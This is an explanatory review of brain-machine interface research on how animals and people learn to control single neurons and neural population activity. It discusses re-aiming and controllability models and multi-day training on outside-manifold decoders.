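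All seven units in this experiment (six single neurons and one mixture of two) came under control, but the researchers had selected units that had already passed an easier stage, in which the rat only had to raise the unit's firing rate. The full training took up to three months. In 58 of 88 sessions, control was better than in the shuffled simulations by a margin of two standard deviations. On the side of the mouth where the units had to fire faster, six of the seven changed their rate with the bottle's position as the task required, but only one did so significantly on the side where they had to fire more slowly. This may not be a general limit on lowering a rate, because earlier training had rewarded increases and some of the neurons fired so little at rest that they had little room to slow down. When four of the neurons had to start trials with a decrease, all four succeeded.

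Many neighbouring neurons also became more active after a trial began, but the conditioned neuron usually did so first. It even led neurons that the researchers had conditioned in earlier sessions and had presumably chosen by the same criteria, which suggests that the lead came from training. If the neighbours had controlled the bottle, they would have moved it less effectively, regardless of their distance from the conditioned neuron. Movement could still explain much of the control, because the rats' heads were fixed but their forelimbs were free, and the researchers chose neurons partly because their activity changed when the forelimb moved.

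Existing movements may also explain why some neurons appear not to learn. *Closed-loop experiments and brain machine interfaces with multiphoton microscopy* describes an experiment in which Hira and colleagues (2014) trained mice to pull a lever and then rewarded the activity of one neuron. If the neuron was already active during lever pulls, the mouse could keep pulling and get as many rewards as before. If the neuron was unrelated to the lever, the mouse learned within 15 minutes to activate it more often without pulling. Other neurons became more active if they happened to fire just before the reward and less active if they fired just after it, regardless of how close they were to the rewarded neuron.

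### Control of single neurons in people

Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, tested whether people could do the same. They linked the firing rate of one neuron in a memory-related part of the brain to the position of a box on a screen, and participants tried to move the box. Every participant could raise the neuron's rate, and performance improved over trials. As performance improved, the neuron's activity became less correlated with that of nearby neurons, although the task didn't require this because the box's position depended only on the one neuron.

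Mental imagery is a plausible explanation for how people control single neurons. Sakurai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cerf and colleagues (2010) in which patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, looked at two familiar images laid over each other. The activity of their neurons controlled which image became clearer. Patients succeeded by focusing on one of the images, which raised the firing rates of some neurons and lowered those of others. They controlled single neurons skilfully, but they did it by thinking about something they already knew. A neuron that responds to a familiar face can be easy to excite because imagining the face excites it, along with many other neurons.

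In *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning*, Kennedy and Cervantes (2022) asked a paralysed man who could not speak to sing a tone silently. He heard feedback from one of 20 recorded units, but some of the other 19 also changed their firing, as we would expect if an imagined action drove a firing pattern shared across units. The study offers only weak evidence about learning because it had one participant and little statistical testing.

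### Moving a neuron and isolating it

A single neuron's axis usually lies partly inside the manifold. Averaged over all n neurons, the squared length of the axis's projection onto the manifold is k/n, the same as the average for a random direction. An axis can lie wholly outside the manifold only if its neuron shares no variation with the rest of the population, which is probably rare. An animal can therefore usually raise a neuron's firing rate by producing a familiar activity pattern that involves that neuron.

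That alone can't explain why single neurons often seem easier to learn than outside-manifold cursor mappings, since those mappings also lie partly inside the manifold. The tasks also set different standards. A monkey moving a cursor had to control two readouts at once, and it counted as fully recovered only if it regained its earlier skill. In the rat experiments, the criterion was based on the neuron's own range. Arduin and colleagues, for example, set their two thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the neuron's recent firing rates. The rat could cross either threshold by producing familiar activity at the right time, much as monkeys do when they learn by reassociation.

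Changing one neuron's activity is harder when its neighbours must stay still. Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the first rises by 2, the second will typically rise by 1.6. We can measure how unusual a joint change is with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the size of the change in standard deviations after rescaling the pair's activity to remove the correlation. The typical joint rise has a distance of 2. Raising the first neuron by 2 while the second stays still has a distance of 2/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 3.3, and raising one by 2 while lowering the other by 2 has a distance of about 6.3.

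With more neighbours, the relevant quantity is R², the share of a neuron's variance that a weighted sum of the neighbours' activity can predict. Changing the neuron's activity while theirs stays constant multiplies the required change by 1/√(1 − R²), which is 5 if R² is 0.96. The true factor may be larger, because some of the unpredicted variation is noise that the animal can't control.

Fetz and Baker required this of pairs of neurons, and their monkeys learned to do it, but that doesn't show that activity left the manifold. Suppose a circuit has two shared patterns, where pattern A raises neuron 1 by 3 and neuron 2 by 2, and pattern B raises neuron 1 by 1 and neuron 2 by 2. Neither pattern changes neuron 1 alone, but increasing A and decreasing B by the same amount raises neuron 1 by 2 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. In a ten-dimensional manifold, an animal could in principle move one neuron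 while holding up to nine others still, as long as the shared patterns affect those neurons in sufficiently different proportions. With 90 neurons, it generally couldn't hold all the other 89 still without leaving the manifold.

Two neurons can share some input and still have firing rates that diverge, so correlation between them doesn't by itself show how separable they are. *Synchrony between cortical neurons during operant conditioning* (1985) reports that 84 of 125 pairs of neurons in monkey motor cortex fired within a millisecond of each other more often than expected by chance, whether or not their slower changes in rate were correlated.

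A more recent experiment, *The control and training of single motor units in isometric tasks*, found a clearer limit on independent control. A motor unit is a motor neuron in the spinal cord or brainstem together with the muscle fibres it drives. Seven people watched the activity of two units in the same shin muscle and tried to reach targets in a two-dimensional space, which required different combinations of activity in the two units. They learned to reach targets with various pairs, but rarely by sending each unit a separate command, and both units usually followed a common input. To keep just one active, participants mostly relied on differences in when the two units stopped firing. Recent activity can change these differences by altering how excitable a motor neuron is.

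The other experiments were weaker tests of whether one neuron can be controlled separately from others. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys learned to control a neuron while the researchers monitored another in the opposite hemisphere. Across 38 experiments, both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but the second showed no further significant change as the monkey gained control of the first. The monkeys weren't rewarded for keeping the second neuron's firing steady, and two neurons in opposite hemispheres probably share less input than close neighbours do. The rat experiments and Patel and colleagues' study also rewarded changes in one neuron without penalising changes in the others. Their results show that a neuron can lead its neighbours or become less correlated with them, but they don't establish that an animal or a person can change the firing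 of any chosen neuron without changing that of others.

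## Why some directions are easy: available commands and controllability

Galgali and Mante suggest that monkeys learn quickly by changing the inputs to motor cortex. If so, the easy directions may be the ones along which those inputs can already push activity. Two computational models develop this idea. In one, the animal searches over a few commands it already uses for ordinary movements. In the other, the inputs respond continuously to the cursor's position, and learning depends on how strongly they can push activity along the directions the decoder reads.

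### Re-aiming

Golub and colleagues found that monkeys reuse old activity patterns. The monkeys could do this by sending a familiar command for a new purpose, such as using the command for a leftward reach to move the cursor up. Neuroscientists call this strategy re-aiming, and it requires no change to the circuit in motor cortex. Menéndez (2021) modelled it with a simulated network in *A Theory of Sensorimotor Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control*. In 2025 the journal eLife published a later version, *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, together with its reviews.

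The theory's main attraction is that it makes the search small. A monkey doesn't know how the decoder works, so it has to find out by trial and error which changes help. Testing changes to the trillions of synapses in motor cortex this way would be very slow, but a reach command has only a few adjustable features, such as direction and speed.

The model represents a command as a short list of numbers, θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K), and turns it into a readout in three steps:

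u = φ(Uθ)

τ dx/dt = −x + W_rec r + W_in u, with r = φ(x)

y = D(r − μ)

Here u and r are the lists of firing rates in an upstream area and in motor cortex, and x is the total drive that each motor cortex neuron has built up. U, W_in and W_rec contain the connection strengths from the command to the upstream area, from the upstream area to motor cortex, and within motor cortex. The function φ replaces negative values with zero, because a firing rate can't be negative. The decoder D subtracts a fixed offset μ and computes two readouts, y. In the main simulations, both areas have 256 neurons and random connections. The command stays constant while the network runs for one simulated second, roughly the time a monkey needs to reach a target.

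Learning changes only θ. For each target readout y*, the model chooses the command that minimises

J(θ) = |y* − y(θ)|² + γ(u₁² + … + u_M²)/M,

where M is the number of upstream neurons. This adds the squared readout error to a cost for upstream firing, and γ sets how heavily the cost counts. The researchers made γ as large as they could while keeping the squared error below 0.05 for all eight targets with the original decoder.

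Doubling the command in this network doubles all the activity, so without a cost, the network could compensate for a decoder that barely responds to the available patterns by sending a very large command. Ignoring the offset μ, suppose the target is at a distance of 1 and a command of length 1 moves the readout a distance a towards it. A command of length s then moves the readout by sa and has a cost of about γs²/2. The sum of the squared remaining distance and this cost, (1 − sa)² + γs²/2, is smallest when s = a/(a² + γ/2), and the readout then covers a fraction a²/(a² + γ/2) of the distance. If γ is 0.08, the readout covers 96% of the distance when a is 1 but only 50% when a is 0.2, even though the command is 2.6 times as long in the second case.

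### Why two commands are enough for some decoders

The simulated experiment followed Sadtler and colleagues' design. During calibration, the researchers set θ₁ and θ₂ to the target's horizontal and vertical coordinates and left every other command at zero. Eight principal components explained 95% of the variance in the resulting activity, and the researchers treated these as the intrinsic manifold. Two commands can produce activity that spans eight dimensions because φ and the connections bend the set of patterns, much as curling a flat sheet of paper makes its two-dimensional surface extend into three dimensions.

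The researchers then worked out every pattern that θ₁ and θ₂ could produce at the end of the second with a limit on the size of the command, a set they call the reachable manifold. Nearly all of its variance lay inside the eight-dimensional intrinsic manifold, so only within-manifold decoders could get large readouts from it. In the plotted examples, the best commands brought most readouts to their targets with the within-manifold decoder but left most of them far short with the outside-manifold decoder. Across 100 decoders of each kind, errors were consistently lower for the within-manifold decoders.

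An eLife reviewer pointed out that this result is expected given the model's assumptions. The same two commands generate both the calibration activity and the activity available for learning, so the two sets of patterns were almost certain to overlap. The simulation shows that re-aiming can produce the difference between the two kinds of decoder, but other models can too.

With more commands, the network can produce more patterns. With about 15 to 20, it controlled outside-manifold decoders as accurately as it had controlled within-manifold decoders with two. Networks connected differently needed fewer than ten. The researchers call this generalised re-aiming and suggest it could explain how monkeys eventually learn outside-manifold mappings over days of training.

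It would also explain why that learning is slow. If an animal tried command directions at random, its chance of picking one within 30° of the best would be one in six with two commands and about one in 140,000 with 15. Feedback makes a real search much more efficient than random guessing, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the number of commands. The researchers found good solutions for two commands by random sampling, but for larger numbers they also needed an optimiser that follows the slope of J, which a monkey can't compute.

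Adding commands doesn't make every direction reachable. The researchers used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², to measure how many dimensions the reachable patterns spread across, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the patterns' covariance matrix. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly and falls towards 1 if a single dimension dominates. As commands were added, it levelled off at about 12 in a network of 256 neurons, because the circuit's smooth dynamics limit what any constant command can produce.

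On this theory, the intrinsic manifold measured on a given day reflects both the circuit's wiring and the commands that the calibration task evoked. The circuit may be able to produce some patterns outside the manifold easily, even though the task never required them. The theory also predicts that animals should learn more slowly after a calibration task that varies more commands, because they would have more commands to search over.

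### A bias in which way the cursor moves fastest

Re-aiming also predicts that after learning a within-manifold mapping, a monkey should be able to push the cursor faster in some directions than in others, because firing rates can't be negative. A neuron that averages 5 spikes a second might rise to 20 but can't fall below 0, so a readout of that neuron can move three times as far up as down. A readout of the difference between two such neurons can range from −20 to 20, so it can move equally far in either direction.

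In the simulated population, the reachable patterns form a cone that widens as activity grows. Activity can grow furthest along the centre of this cone, r̄, so the cursor should move fastest in the direction Dr̄, to which the decoder maps r̄.

The original decoder has no such bias because, Menéndez explains, calibration fits it to features of the activity that differ between targets. Activity along r̄ rises in the same way for every target, so the decoder does not respond to it. But r̄ accounts for much of the variance, so it belongs to the intrinsic manifold. When the experimenters shuffle the factors, the new decoder usually responds to r̄ by chance.

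The researchers tested the prediction on existing recordings from 46 within-manifold sessions with three monkeys. They estimated r̄ from average firing rates before the switch, and estimated the monkey's best progress towards each target from the 50 consecutive trials with the shortest times. Progress was slower for targets further from the predicted direction, with a correlation of −0.41 across 368 combinations of session and target (P < 0.001), compared with −0.66 in the simulations.

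This is better evidence for the theory than the simulated difference between decoders, because the theory could have failed the test. But the predicted direction accounts for only about 17% of the variation in progress. The bias also appeared in simulations with many different patterns of connections, as long as firing rates couldn't be negative, so it is weak evidence about how many commands the monkeys used.

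### Learning that looks specific to single neurons

Re-aiming can also explain much of what looks like control of individual neurons. The researchers simulated a version of Fetz and Baker's task, in which a monkey must raise one neuron's firing rate above another's. They drew 500 random pairs of neurons from the model network and searched for the two commands that best separated each pair.

We can picture a pair of neurons, a and b, by plotting a's rate against b's for every reachable pattern. For many pairs, the patterns fell on both sides of the diagonal where the rates are equal, so one command could raise a above b and another could raise b above a. For other pairs, all the patterns fell on one side, so only one neuron could exceed the other. Some pairs were so closely correlated that the patterns lay along the diagonal, and no command could separate the neurons by much. For most pairs,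 at least one of the two assignments worked.

The simulation therefore predicts that pairs with a strong prior correlation should be harder to separate. The correlation during simulated spontaneous activity did predict the size of the separation, but only weakly. Clancy and colleagues (2014) saw a similar relationship in mice, which tended to perform worse when the neurons they had to separate were more correlated beforehand. They also found that neurons moderately correlated with the rewarded ones were active early in training but silent by the end, whereas the two-command model keeps them active. The researchers suggest that the mice may have used more than two commands.

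Re-aiming can reproduce a result from a different experiment, which seemed to show that the brain can identify which neurons are causing an error. Experimenters rotated the direction in which some of the recorded neurons pushed the cursor and left the others alone. After practice, the rotated neurons had changed their preferred directions more than the others. In a re-aiming simulation with half the neurons rotated by 75°, the rotated neurons again changed more when the network could adjust more than two commands, even though learning had not adjusted any individual neuron. Presumably the patterns that corrected the cursor were mostly ones in which the rotated neurons' activity had shifted.

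The effect disappeared with only two commands. In monkeys it seems to emerge over several days, which would make sense if they start with a few commands and recruit more later. The changes were larger in the simulation (30–60°) than in the monkeys (20–40°), but one reviewer thought comparing the figures took the model too literally, and the researchers agreed.

### Controllability

The re-aiming model treats a command as either in use or not. But inputs that an animal already uses can differ in how strongly they push activity. Engineers measure this with controllability. In the simplest case, activity changes from one time step to the next according to

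hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Buₜ,

where A describes how the circuit carries activity forward and B describes how the inputs u enter it. If activity starts at zero, the latest input contributes Bu to the current activity, the one before it contributes ABu, and an input k steps earlier contributes AᵏBu. The controllability Gramian combines all these contributions:

G = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + … = Σₖ AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ.

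Suppose the network has to raise a readout s = w·h by 1. The total squared input is smallest when each input is proportional to its effect on s, and it then equals 1/(wᵀGw). When wᵀGw is large, small inputs can therefore move the readout a long way.

The variance of the readout is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activity. If the inputs fluctuate independently from step to step with covariance Q, then

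C = Σₖ AᵏBQBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ.

This is the same sum with Q in the middle. When all inputs vary independently and by the same amount, Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, so ranking directions by variance gives the same order as ranking them by controllability. The two rankings can differ when the animal's usual behaviour drives some inputs more than others.

In a two-neuron network with A = 0.5I and B = I, where I is the identity matrix, half of each neuron's activity carries over to the next step, and each neuron has its own input. The Gramian is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …)I = (4/3)I, so raising either neuron's activity by 1 takes a total squared input of 0.75. If the inputs to neurons 1 and 2 have variances of 1 and 0.01 during a baseline task, the neurons' activity has variances of 1.33 and 0.013. A rise of 1 is then 0.87 standard deviations for neuron 1 and 8.7 for neuron 2. The two neurons are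 equally controllable, even though neuron 2 looks ten times as hard to move when judged by past activity.

A second network can produce the same baseline activity from inputs that both have a variance of 1, if the connection to neuron 2 is a tenth as strong. In that network, neuron 2 is actually hard to move.

| Network | Neuron | Activity variance | Squared input needed to raise it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
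| Equal connections, unequal usual inputs | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Equal connections, unequal usual inputs | 2 | 0.013 | 0.75 |
| Unequal connections, equal usual inputs | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Unequal connections, equal usual inputs | 2 | 0.013 | 75 |

Recordings of baseline activity alone can't distinguish these networks. We would have to know what the inputs were, or change them and measure the result.

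The circuit's own dynamics also affect controllability. If neuron 1 kept 90% of its activity at each step and neuron 2 kept none, inputs to neuron 1 would accumulate. Raising neuron 1's activity by 1 would then take a total squared input of 0.19, compared with 1 for neuron 2.

### A network that steers with feedback

Gurnani, Liu and Brunton used controllability to explain why monkeys learn some within-manifold mappings much better than others (*Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, 2026). They trained simulated networks to move a cursor to eight targets. The networks' readouts set the cursor's velocity, as in the monkey experiments. Each network received the target's position, a signal to start moving and, throughout the movement, the remaining error in the cursor's position.

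The researchers then switched to 170 within-manifold and 135 outside-manifold decoders, one at a time. For 200 trials, they retrained only the network's input connections and kept its internal connections fixed. They measured improvement in the share of targets reached as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. The median was 0.9 for within-manifold decoders and 0.4 for outside-manifold ones.

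They also fitted a curve to each learning record to estimate its speed. On this scale, the median speed was 24 for within-manifold decoders and 12 for outside-manifold ones. The middle 90% of speeds ran from 8 to 50 within the manifold and from 6 to 20 outside it, so some within-manifold decoders were slower to learn than the typical outside-manifold one. Retraining on the same decoder with a different sequence of targets gave similar learning curves, so noise alone doesn't explain the spread.

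Because these networks are nonlinear, their controllability depends on their current activity. Gurnani and colleagues calculated it at 300 or more points along the networks' usual trajectories, using terms that correspond to AᵏB in the linear case. At each point, about ten directions accounted for at least 90% of the total controllability. They then measured each decoder's alignment with these directions, relative to the intuitive decoder's. The median relative alignment was 0.71 for within-manifold decoders and 0.29 for outside-manifold ones.

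A statistical model based on two measures of the dynamics explained 52% of the variation in learning speed and 69% of the variation in improvement on decoders left out of the fit. The measures were the decoder's controllability through feedback and how much learning had changed the effect of feedback on the network's activity. Models based on geometry, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, explained 19–26% of the variation in speed and 35–41% of the variation in improvement.

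These figures make the dynamics look more predictive than they are, because they include the average difference between the two kinds of decoder. In their reply to the reviewers, Gurnani and colleagues removed that difference and found that the dynamics explained 19% of the remaining variation in speed and 30% of that in improvement, while the geometric measures explained none. The change in the effect of feedback is also known only after learning, so an experimenter couldn't use it to forecast which decoders an animal will learn.

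### Separating variance from controllability

In most of these simulations, outside-manifold decoders had both low variance and low controllability, so either could have made them hard to learn. To separate the two, Gurnani and colleagues added a second network that converted the cursor error into feedback signals for the main network. The second network sent four signals in some versions and 12 in another.

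In every version, the main networks' activity during the baseline task was similarly low-dimensional, and outside-manifold decoders were equally poorly aligned with the intrinsic manifold. But 12 signals could push activity in more directions than four could. With 12 signals, the gap in controllability between the two kinds of decoder was 0.12, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 with four, and the networks learned both kinds about equally well. With four signals, outside-manifold decoders were harder to learn, even when the researchers gave the second network more adjustable connections. Low variance therefore didn't prevent learning when the inputs could push activity along the necessary directions.

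This is the clearest evidence that controllability, rather than variance itself, sets the limit, but it comes from simulations with only three networks of each design. The networks also learned by gradient descent, which calculates how each connection affects the error. An animal has to discover a useful input by trying it, so it might still take a long time to learn a highly controllable direction that it has never used.

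The model matches the monkeys' neural activity in some respects. In three quarters of the simulated within-manifold mappings, the original manifold explained at least 94% as much variance after learning as before. The corresponding figure for the monkeys was 90%. But variance along the old decoder's directions changed by about 40% in the simulations, compared with an estimated 5–20% in the monkeys. The model also leaves out the delay of roughly 60 milliseconds before visual feedback reaches the brain.

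### Activity that runs in only one direction

A network may be able to reach every state that a task requires, but not in the required order. Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They observed how activity in monkeys' motor cortex normally unfolds over time, then used a brain-computer interface to challenge the monkeys to produce different time courses, including the natural sequence in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it, even though they could see on a screen how to violate the natural sequence and would have been rewarded for it, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work.

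A simple example shows why reversing the natural motion of activity requires a large input. Suppose that activity naturally moves anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, turning 30° at each time step. Continuing this motion takes no input. Holding the activity still takes an input of length 2 sin 15°, or about 0.52, at every step to cancel the turn. Moving it clockwise at the same speed takes an input of length 2 sin 30° = 1 at every step, which is as large as the activity itself.

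The forward and reversed sequences pass through the same points, so they have the same covariance and lie in the same manifold. If inputs can push equally in every direction in the plane, the Gramian over any fixed number of steps is also the same for every direction. The Gramian determines the least input energy needed to reach a given readout by any path, so a task that requires one specific path can be hard even when every direction involved is easy to control.

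The example also suggests that pausing should be easier than reversing. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used their brain activity to move a cursor for between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds. During long movements, the participants sustained their motor cortex activity, which in effect paused its usual course. The species and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results are consistent with inputs that can hold activity against the circuit's dynamics but are too weak to reverse it.

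Using the natural sequences reduces the input that neurons need. Athalye and Khanna and their colleagues found that animals controlling a brain-machine interface reduced this input by reusing the same dynamics for different movements. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on Oby and colleagues' study, describes the result as a limit on rapid change. The experiment doesn't rule out that the monkeys could learn to alter the sequences with much longer training.

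### Where the two models differ

Both models attribute quick learning to changes in the inputs to motor cortex. The adapted planning signals in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* fit re-aiming in particular, because the monkeys planned each movement while the target was hidden, without immediate sensory feedback. Commands set in advance also matter in Gurnani and colleagues' model, because the median improvement with within-manifold decoders fell to 0.22 when they retrained only the feedback connections.

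The two models explain the difficulty of outside-manifold mappings differently. In the re-aiming model, the animal may already have suitable commands but hasn't discovered that they help, while in the feedback model, the inputs may be too weak or too few to produce the activity the decoder requires. Both explanations could be true of the same decoder. Re-aiming accounts for more kinds of experiment, including those on single neurons and rotated decoders. The feedback model explains more of the variation among decoders that lie equally well inside the manifold, but only in simulated networks so far. Gurnani and colleagues leave it to future experiments to estimate the dynamics from recordings and test whether they predict what an animal will learn.

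The reviewers of the re-aiming paper questioned how much its results depend on the details of the model. One argued that a simpler feed-forward network, without connections among the motor cortex neurons, would have been enough. The researchers replied that such a network would need inputs that change over time to reproduce the calibration activity, and that the connections among the neurons affect how many dimensions the commands can reach.

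The reviewers of Gurnani and colleagues' paper found no major weaknesses, but one asked whether the criteria for selecting decoders might be related to learning speed. The researchers had kept only decoders that moved the cursor at a moderate speed from the start, and they promised further analysis of how initial performance relates to learning. The reviewer also asked whether the same measures would explain learning in the networks with 4 or 12 feedback signals. In those networks, the measures explained only 33–35% of the variation in learning speed.

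The other reviewer of the re-aiming paper objected that it didn't compare re-aiming directly with changes in synapses. Outside-manifold mappings require long training, so monkeys might learn them by a different mechanism. The researchers accepted that they hadn't made the comparison and proposed an experiment that could distinguish the explanations. Experimenters would record motor cortex during as wide a range of natural behaviour as possible, so that the measured manifold included everything the animal's commands can produce. They would then give the animal a decoder outside this larger manifold. If the animal can only re-aim, it should fail however long it practises, but if its synapses change, it could eventually succeed.

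## How changing the connections opens new directions

Monkeys can learn outside-manifold mappings if they practise for enough days. Oby and colleagues reported this in 2019, and a patent application, *Method of incremental training to create new patterns of physiological control signals* (2021), describes the procedure and results in detail. The monkeys produced activity they hadn't produced before, but the researchers didn't measure synapses, so the experiments can't show whether the monkeys' connections changed or the monkeys found new commands to send. Simulations help explain why changing the connections could open directions that are hard to reach by changing the input, and why that might take days.

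### Several days of practice in small steps

Two monkeys, L and N, moved a cursor to eight targets using the activity of about 90 units in motor cortex. The researchers made outside-manifold mappings by shuffling units, much as Sadtler and colleagues had, but kept each mapping for days instead of a single session. They estimated the ten-dimensional manifold from the first day's calibration and again chose mappings that lay partly inside it.

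In the main experiments, the monkeys approached the new mapping through a series of blends:

M₂(a) = (1 − a/5)M₂ + (a/5)M₂′, with a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5.

Here M₂ is the intuitive mapping and M₂′ is the full outside-manifold mapping. The researchers added the half step at the end to keep the monkeys willing to try.

The blends keep each mapping close to the one before. Suppose the old and new mappings each had one readout direction, equal in length and at right angles to each other. The five blends would turn the readout 14°, 34°, 56°, 76° and 84° from its original direction, and the full new mapping would turn it 90°. No single step exceeds 23°, so a monkey that had learned to move its activity along one readout would keep at least 92% of that movement on the next.

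Monkey N moved on to the next blend once it had reached at least 80% of targets over 40 trials and its times had stopped improving. The experimenters used their own judgement to decide when monkey L should move on, because it was more likely to give up and they worried that a fixed rule would disrupt its learning. Monkey N completed six such experiments, lasting 6 to 11 days each, and monkey L completed nine, lasting 7 to 16 days each. Performance improved gradually, with setbacks that the researchers attribute to a mix of ordinary skill learning, motivation and unstable recordings.

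The small steps did not work when the researchers fitted them all into one day, which they tried 27 times. In another 11 experiments, the monkeys practised the full mapping from the start for three to seven days, and learning was inconsistent. This suggests that both the small steps and practising over several days matter. The evidence for the steps is a little weaker, because the multi-day experiments with them were generally longer than those without. But the monkeys spent about as long on the full mapping with or without the steps, roughly three to five days on average.

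The researchers scored learning as the share of the lost reward rate that a monkey regained in its best 40 consecutive trials. Picking the best trials from up to 16 days could inflate the scores, but the results were similar when the researchers used only the first or last day on the full mapping.

### Finding new patterns and measuring their effect

A monkey might have improved by reassigning old patterns, as monkeys do with within-manifold mappings. Looking for unfamiliar patterns across all 90 units could not easily rule this out, because a few thousand recorded patterns cover only a small part of such a large space. The researchers therefore looked only at the two dimensions that moved the cursor.

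They took every pattern the monkey had produced with the intuitive mapping and calculated the velocity it would have given under the full outside-manifold mapping. Then they drew the smallest convex outline that enclosed 95% of these velocities. They called the outline a speed limit because the old patterns could rarely have moved the cursor faster than that in any direction. Patterns that exceeded the limit after training counted as new. This test is conservative because it misses any new pattern that produces a speed within the limit.

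Over the days of training, the share of new patterns rose and the fast velocities moved further beyond the limit. If the monkeys had only been using the rarest 5% of their old patterns more often, fast velocities would have become more common but no faster. Outlines drawn around 98% or 100% of the old velocities gave consistent results.

Because the experimenters chose the decoder, they could also calculate exactly how much each pattern moved the cursor towards its target. On days when the patterns lay further beyond the speed limit, this progress had increased more since the first day (r = 0.40, P = 0.0002). Some correlation is expected because both measures come from the same velocities. But new patterns could have pushed the cursor sideways or backwards, and the correlation shows that they tended to push it towards the target, so they contributed directly to the improvement. A correlation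 of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, so better use of old patterns could also have contributed.

Electrodes can also drift over two weeks and pick up different neurons, which would make old activity look new. The researchers kept the spike-detection thresholds fixed and the number of units constant within each experiment. Random drift should be as likely to hinder cursor control as to help it. But they analysed only the successful trials among each day's best 40, which may have favoured drift that happened to help.

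Some of the new patterns were inside the manifold. In the earlier example, the circuit's activity normally stays in the plane of neurons 1 and 2. Suppose the readout is w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and neuron 1 never exceeded 2 before training, so the cursor's top speed was 1.2. A monkey could beat this by producing (3, 1, 0), which gives 1.8 and stays in the plane. It could also produce (2, 1, 1), which gives 2.0, with 1.2 from inside the plane and 0.8 from outside it.

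When the researchers split the monkeys' progress in the same way, they found that the gain came mainly from activity inside the manifold for some targets and outside it for others. Sometimes one part pushed the cursor the wrong way and the other more than made up for it. The comparisons averaged all the patterns for each target, so noise in individual units can't easily explain the results. The monkeys had therefore overcome two limits by changing which neurons fire together and by enlarging their repertoire inside the manifold. Golub and colleagues saw little sign of the second change within a single session.

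### Two routes with different preferences

A one-layer network shows why it matters whether learning changes the input or the connections. Let its activity be h = Mz, where z is the input and M holds the connection strengths, and let the readout be s = w·h, where w has length one. Suppose learning follows the gradient, meaning it changes each adjustable number in proportion to that number's effect on s.

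If only the input can change, its effect on s is Mᵀw. A step of size η adds ηMᵀw to z, and the readout changes by

Δs = wᵀM(ηMᵀw) = η wᵀMMᵀw.

If only the connections can change, their effect on s is the matrix wzᵀ. A step adds ηwzᵀ to M, and the readout changes by

Δs = wᵀ(ηwzᵀ)z = η|z|².

Let M = diag(3, 1, 0.1), so that each input drives its own neuron, with strengths of 3, 1 and 0.1. Per unit of step size, changing the input moves readouts of the three neurons at speeds of 9, 1 and 0.01, while changing the connections moves all three at |z|².

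The matrix MMᵀ is the controllability Gramian of a network that carries no activity over from one moment to the next. Learning through the input is therefore fast along controllable directions and slow along the rest. The speed of learning through the connections does not depend on controllability, because the change wzᵀ directly links the active inputs to the neurons with nonzero weight in w, however weak the old links were.

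This is only an illustration, and part of the preference for some directions returns in a deeper network. Suppose h = M₂M₁z. A step on the last layer, M₂, moves the readout at a speed of |M₁z|², which is again the same for every direction w. A step on the first layer, M₁, moves it at |z|² wᵀM₂M₂ᵀw, because its effects pass through M₂, as an input's would. The table uses the identity matrix for M₁, with M₂ = diag(3, 1, 0.1) and |z| = 1.

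| Readout | Speed, input changes | Speed, last layer changes | Speed, both layers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The fastest direction is 900 times as fast as the slowest when only the input changes, but about ten times as fast when both layers change. These ratios are more meaningful than a comparison between columns, because a step in firing rates and a step in synaptic strength may differ in size.

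Networks also use the same connections in many situations. For example, if a cursor has to go up for one target and down for another, the readout must rise for an input z₁ and fall for an input z₂. The gradient of the difference between the two readouts is w(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ, and the difference grows at a rate of |z₁ − z₂|². For inputs of length one, this rate is 2 if they are at right angles but only 0.2 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. It is therefore hard for a network to learn to treat similar situations differently, whichever direction the readout uses. In a recurrent network, where the same connections act at every moment, each change also passes through the circuit's existing dynamics, which favour some directions over others.

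### When the network has to learn its own error signal

The calculation assumed that every connection changes by the right amount. This requires each neuron to get an error signal proportional to its weight in w, and a monkey with a new decoder doesn't know those weights. If the circuit uses a different signal v, the readout changes by η(w·v)|z|², so the speed of learning depends on how well v matches w.

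In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) trained a simulated recurrent network to move a cursor, switched it to a within- or outside-manifold mapping, and retrained the connections among its neurons. In the first version, they calculated each neuron's correct error from the decoder itself. The 20 networks they tested learned both kinds of mapping equally well, with no difference in learning time under the main training method. A more biologically realistic learning rule was slightly slower for outside-manifold mappings.

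Gurnani and colleagues had found a large gap between the two kinds of mapping when they retrained only their networks' input connections. The two sets of simulations differ in other ways, but the one-layer calculation predicts the contrast between their results.

Performance was high as long as at least 40% of the network's manifold overlapped with the one the new decoder required. The connections changed by about the same amount for both kinds of mapping, whereas earlier simulations by Wärnberg and Kumar had suggested that outside-manifold learning is slow because it needs larger changes in synapses. Feulner and Clopath attribute the disagreement to how the two studies simulated the switch.

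With intermediate levels of noise in the error signal, the networks relearned within-manifold mappings better than outside-manifold ones. The same was true when only some neurons received the signal, or when only some connections could change. Leaving neurons without a signal hurt performance more than preventing connections from changing. If every neuron received a signal, performance stayed fairly high even when only 20% of the connections could change.

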